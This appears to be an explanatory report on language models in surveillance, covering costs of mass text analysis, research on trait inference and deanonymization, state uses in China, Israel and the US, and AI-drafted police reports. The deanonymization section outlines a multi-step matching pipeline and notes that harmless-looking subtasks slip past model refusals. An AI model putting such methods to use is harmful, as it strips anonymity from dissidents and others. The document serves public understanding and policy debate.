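The human readers would need about 133,000 hours, which would take almost 17,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Having Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite write a 100-word summary on each person would add about $170 a day, since Google charges more for text the model writes than for text it reads. The total would be roughly 21 cents per person per year.

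Speech costs more to process than text. Google estimates that its transcription model costs about half a cent per minute. If each person also spent ten minutes a day on the phone, transcribing the calls would cost $50,000 a day. That is 125 times the cost of reading the text, but still a small fraction of what human listeners would cost.

Video costs even more to process. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing footage from all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold every year. Google's prices haven't yet fallen like this. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs slightly more than the older 3.1 version, although it may also be more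 capable.

These figures leave out the cost of obtaining and storing the data, which may be much larger than the cost of analysing it. Patel's estimate assumes that the government can get footage from every camera, many of which presumably belong to shops and homeowners. A state might also have to run an open-weight model on its own computers if commercial providers refused the work. But analysing text that an agency already holds is now so cheap that legislators have little time left to write rules before mass analysis becomes affordable.

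### Inferring personal traits

A model can also work out facts that a writer never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016, from 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Nine models then guessed the same traits from the comments.

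GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label in 85.5 percent of cases, and one of its top three guesses matched in 95.2 percent. It was most accurate on sex, at about 98 percent, and least accurate on income, at 62.5 percent. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and similar details from the text, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent, which is still high for text with no explicit mention of a place.

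Labelling the profiles took the researchers about 112 hours, which they valued at $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or 4 cents per profile.

The accuracy figures apply only to traits that a careful human reader could infer, because the researchers scored the models against labels they had assigned themselves and left out those they were unsure of. They also took comments from forums that were likely to reveal such traits. GPT-4 would therefore do worse on an average person's posts. The experiment is better evidence that a model can replace a human profiler than that it can infer everyone's income or age.

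### Finding the person behind an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify a person from their traits. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers verify who they were. An LLM summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, web addresses and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for a person who fitted the description.

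The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67 percent recall), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Of the answers it gave, 90 percent were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

The researchers also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, 33 of whom had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of these 33, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no confirmed identities to check the names against, so this result is less certain.

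For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the web search with a four-step procedure. An LLM first extracts identifying details from each account. Software then converts these details into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses the numbers to find the most similar profiles in a large pool. A stronger LLM compares the leading candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the user discards matches below a chosen score. A stricter cut-off raises precision but lowers recall.

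The table shows recall at 99 percent precision. The older method adapts a 2008 technique that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Task | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall with LLMs | Recall with older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match users across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
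| Match Reddit users' earlier and later comments, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | Near 0% |

In the LinkedIn test, recall was only 4.4 percent without the step in which an LLM compares candidates. The film test was hard because users had mentioned only 2.5 films on average in both places. Recall rose from 1.2 percent for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 17 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more, so the risk grows as people post more details.

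Recall would probably be lower than these figures for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't protecting their identity, and may have posted more revealing details than a dissident would. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also likely to be more alike than a public account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Even with much lower recall, a government could expose many people by running the system on every account on a large forum.

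### Why cheap reading is not accurate detection

Suppose 100 of the million people in the earlier example are planning an attack, and a detector flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 99 plotters and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be right.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
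| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 50% |

These rates are invented, and even the first may be optimistic. Few plotters' messages are available for testing, so an agency would struggle to measure how many its detector catches.

A second check could remove many of the false alarms. Running the day's text from all 10,098 flagged people through Gemini 4 Neon would cost about $80. If this model had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people would still be flagged. But both models could wrongly flag the same text, such as a novelist's draft about a bombing. Human readers might catch such mistakes, but they would need about 1,350 hours to read one day's flagged text, so human labour would again limit the system.

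A detector's flags are much more likely to be right when a government is looking for something common. If 5 percent of the population criticises the government in private, the original detector would flag 49,500 critics and 9,500 other people, so 84 percent of its flags would be right. Cheap automated reading is therefore better suited to monitoring political opinion than to finding terrorists, though finding terrorists is easier to defend in public. A government that mainly wants to intimidate people can also tolerate many errors, since people may censor themselves whether or not the system judges them correctly.

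False alarms limit deanonymization in the same way. In the tests above, every account had a true match among the candidates, which wouldn't be the case in a real search. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, R is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that the system links to someone. If R is 50 percent and both W and F are 1 percent, precision is 98 percent when every account has a match, but falls to 33 percent when only one account in 100 has one.

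Lermen and colleagues estimate that a system that answers only when very confident could still find 9 percent of matchable users at 90 percent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, this requires the system to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, and a single false match among them would have made the rate about 200 times too high. The estimate must therefore rest on a test with no false matches, and 5,000 accounts are too few to establish such a low rate.

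### Whether older methods could already do this

Computer scientists were identifying people in supposedly anonymous data long before LLMs. As Lermen and colleagues recount, Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87 percent of Americans. Another team found that four records of where a person was and when could uniquely identify 95 percent of people in a mobile-phone dataset. A state that holds phone-location records can therefore learn a great deal about its population without a language model.

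This objection is strong for structured data, such as locations, purchases and call records, which ordinary software can match at low cost. It's much weaker for free text, because earlier methods needed someone to turn posts into neat lists of attributes first, which was practical only for important targets. Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the change is mainly in cost.

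The comparison with the older method may exaggerate the improvement, because the older method was designed for film ratings, not career histories. The Reddit film test is fairer, since both methods received the same film titles, estimated ratings and dates. LLMs still did better there, but they found only 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent precision. LLMs probably help most when people or organisations have only public posts to work with, such as a stalker, a company or a small agency. An intelligence service with access to phone networks already had other ways to find people.

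### Replacing people who might refuse

Surveillance states have needed many people to cooperate. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinions, argues in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that AI could remove this need. About 1 percent of East Germans served as informants, besides the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. The Soviet KGB repeatedly purged its ranks to keep them loyal. Barak warns that AI workers might never leak documents, report abuses or disobey an illegal order.

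Barak imagines an American tax agency staffed by AI agents. Its leaders could order investigations of thousands of political opponents, and each agent would receive what looked like an ordinary tax file. A human auditor might read the news, notice that the targets were all critics of the government, and talk to a journalist. An AI agent given only one file may be unable to detect the pattern, even if its developers trained it to refuse political persecution.

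Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably stop people from using models for deanonymization, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. For example, a model that refuses to unmask a dissident may still summarise the dissident's posts.

A few refusals can matter a great deal, although the number of Stasi informants suggests that human conscience has often been a weak safeguard. Patel cites the East German border guards who declined to shoot at the crowds in 1989. Edward Snowden showed that a single person with access can expose a secret programme when he revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records in 2013. An agency that replaced most of its analysts with software would have fewer people who could do this.

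A government would still need people to arrest, try and guard its opponents. Barak doesn't consider this much of an obstacle, because the state already has a monopoly on violence. It could still be an obstacle if police officers or judges realised they were taking part in persecution, but they might not see a fully documented tax prosecution that way.

Barak also argues that AI can expand both surveillance and oversight. An outside auditor could use a model to examine every case a tax agency opened and test whether the agency investigated government critics unusually often. This would reveal the pattern that no single agent could see, provided the auditor was independent of the agency's leaders and had access to the records. Outsiders rarely get such access to secret programmes.

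## Governments' documented use of language models for surveillance

Governments rarely announce that they use LLMs to watch people, so most of the public evidence comes from leaks, anonymous insiders, procurement documents and AI companies' reports on their own users. Many systems that news reports call AI surveillance only match database records or recognise faces, and there is no evidence that they use an LLM.

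### Chinese users who asked ChatGPT for help

OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in China, but people there can reach it through VPNs, which hide their location. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), one of several OpenAI reports on accounts it banned, describes a group of users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool would collect posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, find calls to protest about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that these results had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

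Another account in the group debugged code for the tool. The model most often listed in the code for analysing the posts was a small version of Meta's Llama. This is good evidence that someone was building a monitoring tool around an LLM, but OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone used it.

Later cases are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a social-media "probe" that would scan for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to warn police when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were travelling. ChatGPT only helped write the proposal, and the proposed system would use ordinary database matching to compare transport bookings with police records.

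In a third case, users whose prompts resembled the language of China's public security system asked ChatGPT for a tool to watch "key persons" online. The tool would collect their "harmful" posts, download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

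OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. According to one report, there were 300 operators in a single province. The user also described using AI to monitor and profile people and to translate text, mostly with open-weight models on local computers. One monthly report named the Chinese LLMs DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the computer-vision model YOLOv8.

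OpenAI found online activity that matched several of the user's other claims, including a fake obituary for a living dissident and a rare hashtag attacking Japan's prime minister. The user therefore probably knew about real operations. The matches don't confirm the claims about DeepSeek and Qwen, because monitoring leaves no public trace.

OpenAI can see only what people type into its own products. A police bureau that runs DeepSeek on its own computers would never appear in OpenAI's reports, so the reports probably miss most Chinese use of LLMs for surveillance. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, because it uses the reports to promote what it calls "democratic AI". But it repeatedly states what it couldn't verify, and says the accounts in its October 2025 report seemed to show use by individuals rather than adoption by whole institutions.

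### A leaked prompt for sorting the news

A leaked dataset shows in more detail how an LLM can do this work. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese technology company Baidu. The dataset is 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

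The China Media Project (2025), a research group, analysed a small part of it. Each article comes with the same prompt, which tells an LLM to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model must assign the article to one of 38 categories and return its answer in a format that other software can read. Military information, social developments and current affairs are the highest-priority categories.

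For example, the dataset includes an article with advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. The prompt's "social developments" category includes social problems and emergencies, so an LLM would probably put the article there. Another program could then add it to a report for officials. The categories depend only on an article's subject, so a false rumour and an accurate report about the same arrest would go into the same one.

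The prompt's stated ultimate purpose is "public opinion monitoring services". In China, this industry tracks online discussion for paying clients, and a newspaper reported in 2013 that 57 percent of those clients were local governments. The prompt doesn't include instructions to delete anything or identify an author, so people or other software would have to do that.

The dataset is strong evidence that someone in China has used or planned to use LLMs to sort political news on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of who did so. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu created the data, and Baidu also rents servers to other organisations. It is also unclear whether a company or a regulator chose the categories.

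### Censorship in China

Chinese law requires online platforms to find and remove banned content, which has created a market for software that does so. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes products from Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Baidu's product screens text, images and video using models from its Ernie family, which includes LLMs. It blocks clear violations and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the next version. Tencent sells a system that can check workplace group chats, but the study doesn't show that it contains an LLM.

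Ryan and colleagues also examined more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. Employers still wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise satire and coded language, and most often offered about $420 to $840 a month. LLMs can now explain many jokes, so the need for reviewers may shrink. However, reviewers also have to know what officials have recently forbidden, which may not be written down anywhere.

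These systems mainly control what people can read, but they can also lead to police action. Baidu reports having cooperated with police on more than 100 criminal cases involving fraud and cybercrime. Platforms could use the same channel to report political speech.

### Police, prosecutors and prisons in China

Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its DeepSeek-linked platform analyses suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. The platform draws on video cameras and other sensors, but DeepSeek's main models processed only text at the time, so other software must have turned the video into descriptions first. The LLM may have done little more than summarise the results.

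These official announcements are also publicity, because DeepSeek had become famous in January 2025 and local officials had good reason to look modern. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in China's city-wide surveillance platforms is at a fairly early stage.

The evidence about prosecutors is more specific. In 2023 the Shanghai prosecution service began training LLMs on more than 200,000 legal documents, and it added DeepSeek in March 2025. Its system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison must explain why and submit a form for approval.

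Under this procedure, prosecutors must justify disagreeing with the model, which reverses the usual idea of human review. Because disagreeing takes extra work, busy prosecutors have a reason to accept the model's recommendation even when it is wrong. The rule could still reduce arbitrary differences between prosecutors, which Chinese courts have tried to do with sentencing software since at least 2006.

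Shanghai also has an older platform, the 206 System, which the Chinese company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It scores how dangerous a suspect is using more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. The scoring is statistical, and there is no evidence that it depends on an LLM. iFlyTek also makes an LLM called Spark, which 89 judicial bodies were using by October 2024.

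Officials say AI makes justice faster and more consistent in China, which has large case backlogs and too few trained lawyers. In Anhui province, another iFlyTek system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70 percent. It handles common offences such as theft and dangerous driving. The study doesn't confirm that the system runs on an LLM or give a figure for errors, and prosecutors can save time by reading less of the evidence.

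In March 2025, prison authorities in Fujian province said they were using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" that links facts about each prisoner, including communications, family background and risk assessments. Staff use it to predict prisoners' behaviour and decide how to manage them. LLMs are well suited to extracting names and relationships from letters or interview notes, but an extraction error could affect how guards treat a prisoner, who cannot see the file.

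### Models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

Most Chinese LLMs work poorly in the languages of China's ethnic minorities, which have too few speakers to attract much commercial investment. This has given some of these minorities a degree of protection from automated monitoring, which the government is now paying to remove.

In 2023 China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its main research areas is using these models to analyse public opinion. The laboratory plans a platform that would collect posts, pictures and videos, identify topics and emotions, and give officials early warnings. Its stated reason is that people spread false information online to undermine "ethnic unity", which could lead to serious incidents.

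Ryan and colleagues say that the government is developing these tools and already testing some of them. The laboratory's website is strong evidence of what its researchers intend, but doesn't show that police act on the results. The plans also cover speakers of these languages in countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. These speakers could include Uyghurs who have left China.

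Better models for small languages could also help their speakers. The state has presented earlier translation software as a way to connect ethnic groups, and a Tibetan-speaking patient could use an LLM to understand a Chinese-speaking doctor. But a model that can translate Tibetan well enough for a patient can also classify Tibetan posts for the police.

### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, has trained an LLM on Palestinians' intercepted conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, relies on three Israeli security sources and quotes a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli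 AI company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees worked on the project as reservists.

The unit built its own model because existing ones handled formal written Arabic but not the dialects people speak. OpenAI had also refused to give the unit direct access to its model. One source said the training data contain 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. If all of those words came from conversations, they would amount to about 11 million hours of speech at 150 words a minute. The Jerusalem Post reports that the data include Lebanese dialects.

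Ordinary conversations are useful for training the model because they show how people talk. A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they are waiting outside a school. The call has no intelligence value, but the source called such data "gold" for training. The model is therefore trained partly on conversations of people who are not suspected of anything, and it could later be used to cast suspicion on them or their neighbours.

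Officers want to use the model to answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them have ever met. To answer reliably, the model would probably also need to search stored intercepts. It was still in training in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

The Israeli army already uses smaller language models, which may not count as LLMs, to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Two sources said the models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another source said the army has used language models to predict who might throw stones during a raid.

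Commanders in the West Bank who don't know Arabic can read the translated material without asking Unit 8200's linguists, and use it to choose people to arrest. One source said that sometimes a commander "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". If software has listed 5,000 people, the commander can easily find 100 to arrest, even if most of the 5,000 would never harm anyone. Several sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy.

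Faster translation could help the army stop an attack, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said such tools might detect threats people would miss. She also warned of false connections and serious mistakes. The army said it uses technology through a rigorous process meant to ensure "maximum accuracy", but gave no figures on prevented attacks or wrongful arrests.

+972 Magazine also discusses Lavender, an Israeli program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, based on characteristics it had learned to associate with membership in an armed group. The investigation does not show that Lavender was an LLM.

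### Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) hired an outside law firm to review the allegations and said its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting the Guardian's report. The company then disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services, as Lawfare recounts.

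According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the Israeli military transcribed and translated intercepted calls, then compared the results with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. Microsoft president Brad Smith confirmed that Israel's defense ministry had used the company's AI services but didn't publicly identify an LLM among them. The case is therefore strong evidence of mass surveillance with commercial technology, but only weak evidence that language models were involved.

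The withdrawal may have had little effect on the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data beforehand and suffered no operational damage. According to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, the Guardian reported that the data left Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands soon after the newspaper's first story, apparently for Amazon's cloud. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft also continued to supply the defence ministry with other products.

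### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The clearest public example of an LLM in American domestic enforcement is a Palantir system that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to process tips from the public about people they suspect of breaking the law. The system is listed in the 2025 inventory of AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security has to publish. An LLM summarises each tip, and the system translates those in other languages. Investigators then decide which tips to pursue.

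ICE says it uses the tool to find urgent cases faster and spend less time sorting tips. This benefit is plausible, since a report of human trafficking shouldn't wait behind hundreds of complaints about neighbours. But a summary can make a vague or malicious tip sound more solid than the original. The inventory confirms that the tool exists, but doesn't show how often the summaries are wrong or how many arrests follow from them.

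Much of Palantir's other work for ICE involves combining records. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose people to deport and track who has left. Ordinary software can do this by matching names, addresses and visa dates. Even without a language model, such a system can affect far more people than the tip reader.

The role of LLMs in screening visa holders is less certain. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The report didn't identify the type of AI, and either an LLM or a keyword search followed by human reading could do this work.

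In court testimony later that year, a Homeland Security official described a more manual process, in which analysts worked through a list of more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hostility to Israel. The testimony shows that the government could find people to deport for their opinions without an LLM, though it doesn't rule out the use of AI elsewhere in the programme.

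### Who can challenge the result

People's chances of contesting a decision differ more between these countries than the technology does.

| Programme | People affected | Legal basis | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese online monitoring and censorship | Internet users in general, with extra attention to minorities and dissidents | Cybersecurity and AI rules that require platforms to police content | No formal way to appeal against a removal |
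| Shanghai prosecutors' system | Criminal suspects | Criminal law and official orders to adopt AI | A trial, in courts under Communist Party control |
| Israeli language models | Palestinians under military rule | Military orders, including detention without charge | Review by a military judge, largely on secret evidence |
| ICE tip processing | People named in tips, mainly immigrants | Immigration and criminal law | Immigration or criminal courts, then higher courts |
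| US visa screening | Foreign students and scholars | Immigration law | Limited for a cancelled visa, wider for a deportation |

Chinese online monitoring comes closest to mass domestic surveillance. Israel's surveillance of Palestinians is similarly broad, but most of them are not Israeli citizens and can't vote for the government that watches them. The two American programmes are narrower, although anyone can be the subject of a tip.

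A trial offers little protection if the defence can't examine the evidence. Two academics with access to Shanghai's 206 System found that prosecutors gave defendants the system's final recommendation but not its data, methods or accuracy. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 percent of defendants. Israel's administrative detention lasts six months at a time and can be renewed. A detainee who can't see the evidence can't show that a model mistranslated a phone call.

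Immigrants in the United States can go before a judge, but the court may never examine how an LLM was used in their case. If a model's faulty summary sends officers to someone's home and they find that the person's visa has expired, the court will consider the visa. People can sometimes avoid this problem by challenging a whole policy. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled for associations of academics that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and scholars for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The associations didn't have to prove what software had identified the people targeted.

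## Police use of language models

Courts rarely learn which software first drew attention to a suspect, but they rely on police reports, and an LLM may now write the first draft of those reports. A police report is often the only official record of an incident, and it influences decisions about charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*).

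### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras, launched a report-writing tool called Draft One in 2024. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer selects the recordings, the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and indicates whether there was an arrest. Draft One then suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate. An LLM from OpenAI turns all this into a narrative of about 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where information is missing.

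The model works from the transcript and doesn't process the video. If a suspect silently raises a fist, the draft will include it only if someone mentions it aloud or the officer adds it later. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while recording and to repeat what people tell them. This may produce fuller reports, but an officer's spoken interpretation of an event can then become the model's main evidence for it.

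The officer must edit the draft and sign a statement that it matches their recollection. Police departments can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before submitting the report. Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. These checks encourage officers to read the draft, but an officer can delete the absurd sentences and shorten a few others without comparing anything with the recording.

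Draft One is disabled by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but departments can change this. The default therefore protects people in the most serious cases only where the local police keep it.

### Whether it saves time

Axon has promoted Draft One with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82 percent. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, assigning 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

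| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| Those under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Those under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

The table's intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The first row is too imprecise to be useful because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The other rows are more precise but exclude slow reports, which could hide an effect on long ones. A better estimate comes from an analysis of all 755 reports that gives less weight to extreme times. It is consistent with anything from a 20 percent saving to a 20 percent increase, but not with a saving close to 82 percent.

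One reason for this result is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers must also enter every witness, suspect and piece of property into a database, which Draft One didn't do for them. Many officers already used templates for common incidents. The tool could therefore speed up the narrative without noticeably shortening the whole job. This may partly explain why Fort Collins, according to KQED, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it.

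Anchorage police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved on writing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Axon responded to the research by saying that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, says he thinks officers felt faster, even though they weren't, because writing with AI takes less mental effort, which "feels like time savings".

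The trial covered one department and a 2024 version of the software, so a newer version might save time. But the independent evidence is much stronger than Axon's total, which isn't based on a comparison with similar officers who worked without the tool.

### Whether the reports are any good

In a later experiment on report quality, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of 22 years. Of the 80 reports, 20 came from Draft One, according to the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports about the same as the others on overall quality but lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

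This is moderate evidence of a problem. The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038, which is fairly weak when researchers test six aspects of quality, and it is based on only 20 AI-assisted reports. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader. To find out how many facts were wrong, researchers would have to compare each report with the recording.

The evidence is stronger that supervisors can't reliably spot AI writing. They guessed which reports involved AI no better than chance, and they approved about 22 percent of reports whether or not AI was involved. A department that wants extra checks on AI-assisted reports therefore needs them to be labeled.

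Axon ran a blind study with 24 outside reviewers and found that Draft One improved terminology and coherence without making reports less complete or objective. The company stood to gain from this result, but it describes a reasonable design in which two people rated each narrative.

Supporters also note that a transcript can capture speech the officer didn't notice or doesn't remember, according to a newsletter from the US Justice Department's COPS Office. This could make a report more complete, and sometimes fairer to a suspect. But it is hard to reconcile with the statement that officers sign, since they can't recall a remark they never heard. An officer who reads the model's draft before writing anything may also come to remember the incident as the draft describes it.

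### Why deleted drafts matter in court

Suppose a suspect says "yeah" several times while an officer is talking, to show that he is listening, and the police report says he agreed that he had started the fight. The body-camera recording can reveal the mistake, but not whether the model misread the word or the officer added the confession. A jury should trust the officer's other testimony much less if the officer lied than if the officer carelessly missed the model's error.

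Draft One originally made this question almost impossible to answer because it deleted the draft when the officer closed the window. EFF (2025) found that the audit logs recorded only that someone had requested a draft and signed the statement. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it, but they can't hand over a deleted draft.

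Axon also argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. That argument is reasonable for an officer's own revisions, but much weaker when a company's software wrote the first draft.

The missing records made research harder too. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each report to include a disclosure that staff could search for. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any AI-assisted police narratives.

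### Disclosure laws in California and Utah

California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, requires police who use AI to write any part of a report to name the program in the report and include the statement, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct, and the agency must keep the first AI draft as long as it keeps the final report, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Agencies must also record who used the AI and which footage it used.

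Utah passed a narrower law, SB 180, earlier in 2025. Under it, AI-assisted police reports must carry a disclaimer and the author must certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but police don't have to keep the AI's draft. A defence lawyer in Utah can therefore learn that an LLM helped write a report, but not which sentences it wrote.

Axon responded to the new legal requirements by announcing a feature that saves the original draft. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default. Because of California's law, departments across the country can now save original drafts, but the law doesn't require most of them to.

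Even with the saved draft, a reader can't fully separate the officer's words from the model's. Officers can type or dictate details before the model writes anything, and Axon doesn't store what they enter. If an officer falsely types that a suspect reached for a knife, the claim will appear in the "AI-generated" draft and may look like the model's invention. The audit log shows that the officer added something, but not what it was. Legislators could fix this by requiring agencies to keep the officer's additions with the draft.

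### Searching cameras, case files and social media

Police can also use AI to search material they already hold. An investigator might type "white van with a ladder on the roof" instead of watching 200 hours of video. A model trained on images and their captions then finds the frames that best match the description. Similar software can search witness statements or social-media posts by meaning, and an LLM can summarise the results.

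The result is only a lead, because many white vans have ladders. An officer may be more confident about stopping the wrong one because a computer suggested it. The same search box accepts "people carrying protest signs", so the limits on such a system depend on who may search it, for what reasons, and whether anyone reviews the searches afterwards.

Police often buy these tools as part of a package. Proof News reports that the city council of Rialto, California, approved a $14.3 million, nine-year contract that included AI search for surveillance cameras, AI-written reports, live translation and drones. In Kennewick, Washington, a new Axon contract would have cost about the same with or without AI. The police department bought the AI features but has not turned them on, because it first wants to decide when officers may use them.

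Kennewick's caution may be hard for smaller departments to copy. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and few have anyone who can evaluate AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. When a supplier adds AI to equipment these agencies already use, they can acquire it without separately deciding whether they need it.

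### The football match that never happened

The best-documented failure of an LLM in police research occurred in Birmingham, England. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing for a November 6 match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On October 16, a local safety group advised by the force recommended that no visiting fans attend. After strong public criticism, the group asked for a written report so that it could reconsider on October 24.

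That report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. Someone working for the force had searched for information with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on LLMs, which fabricated the match.

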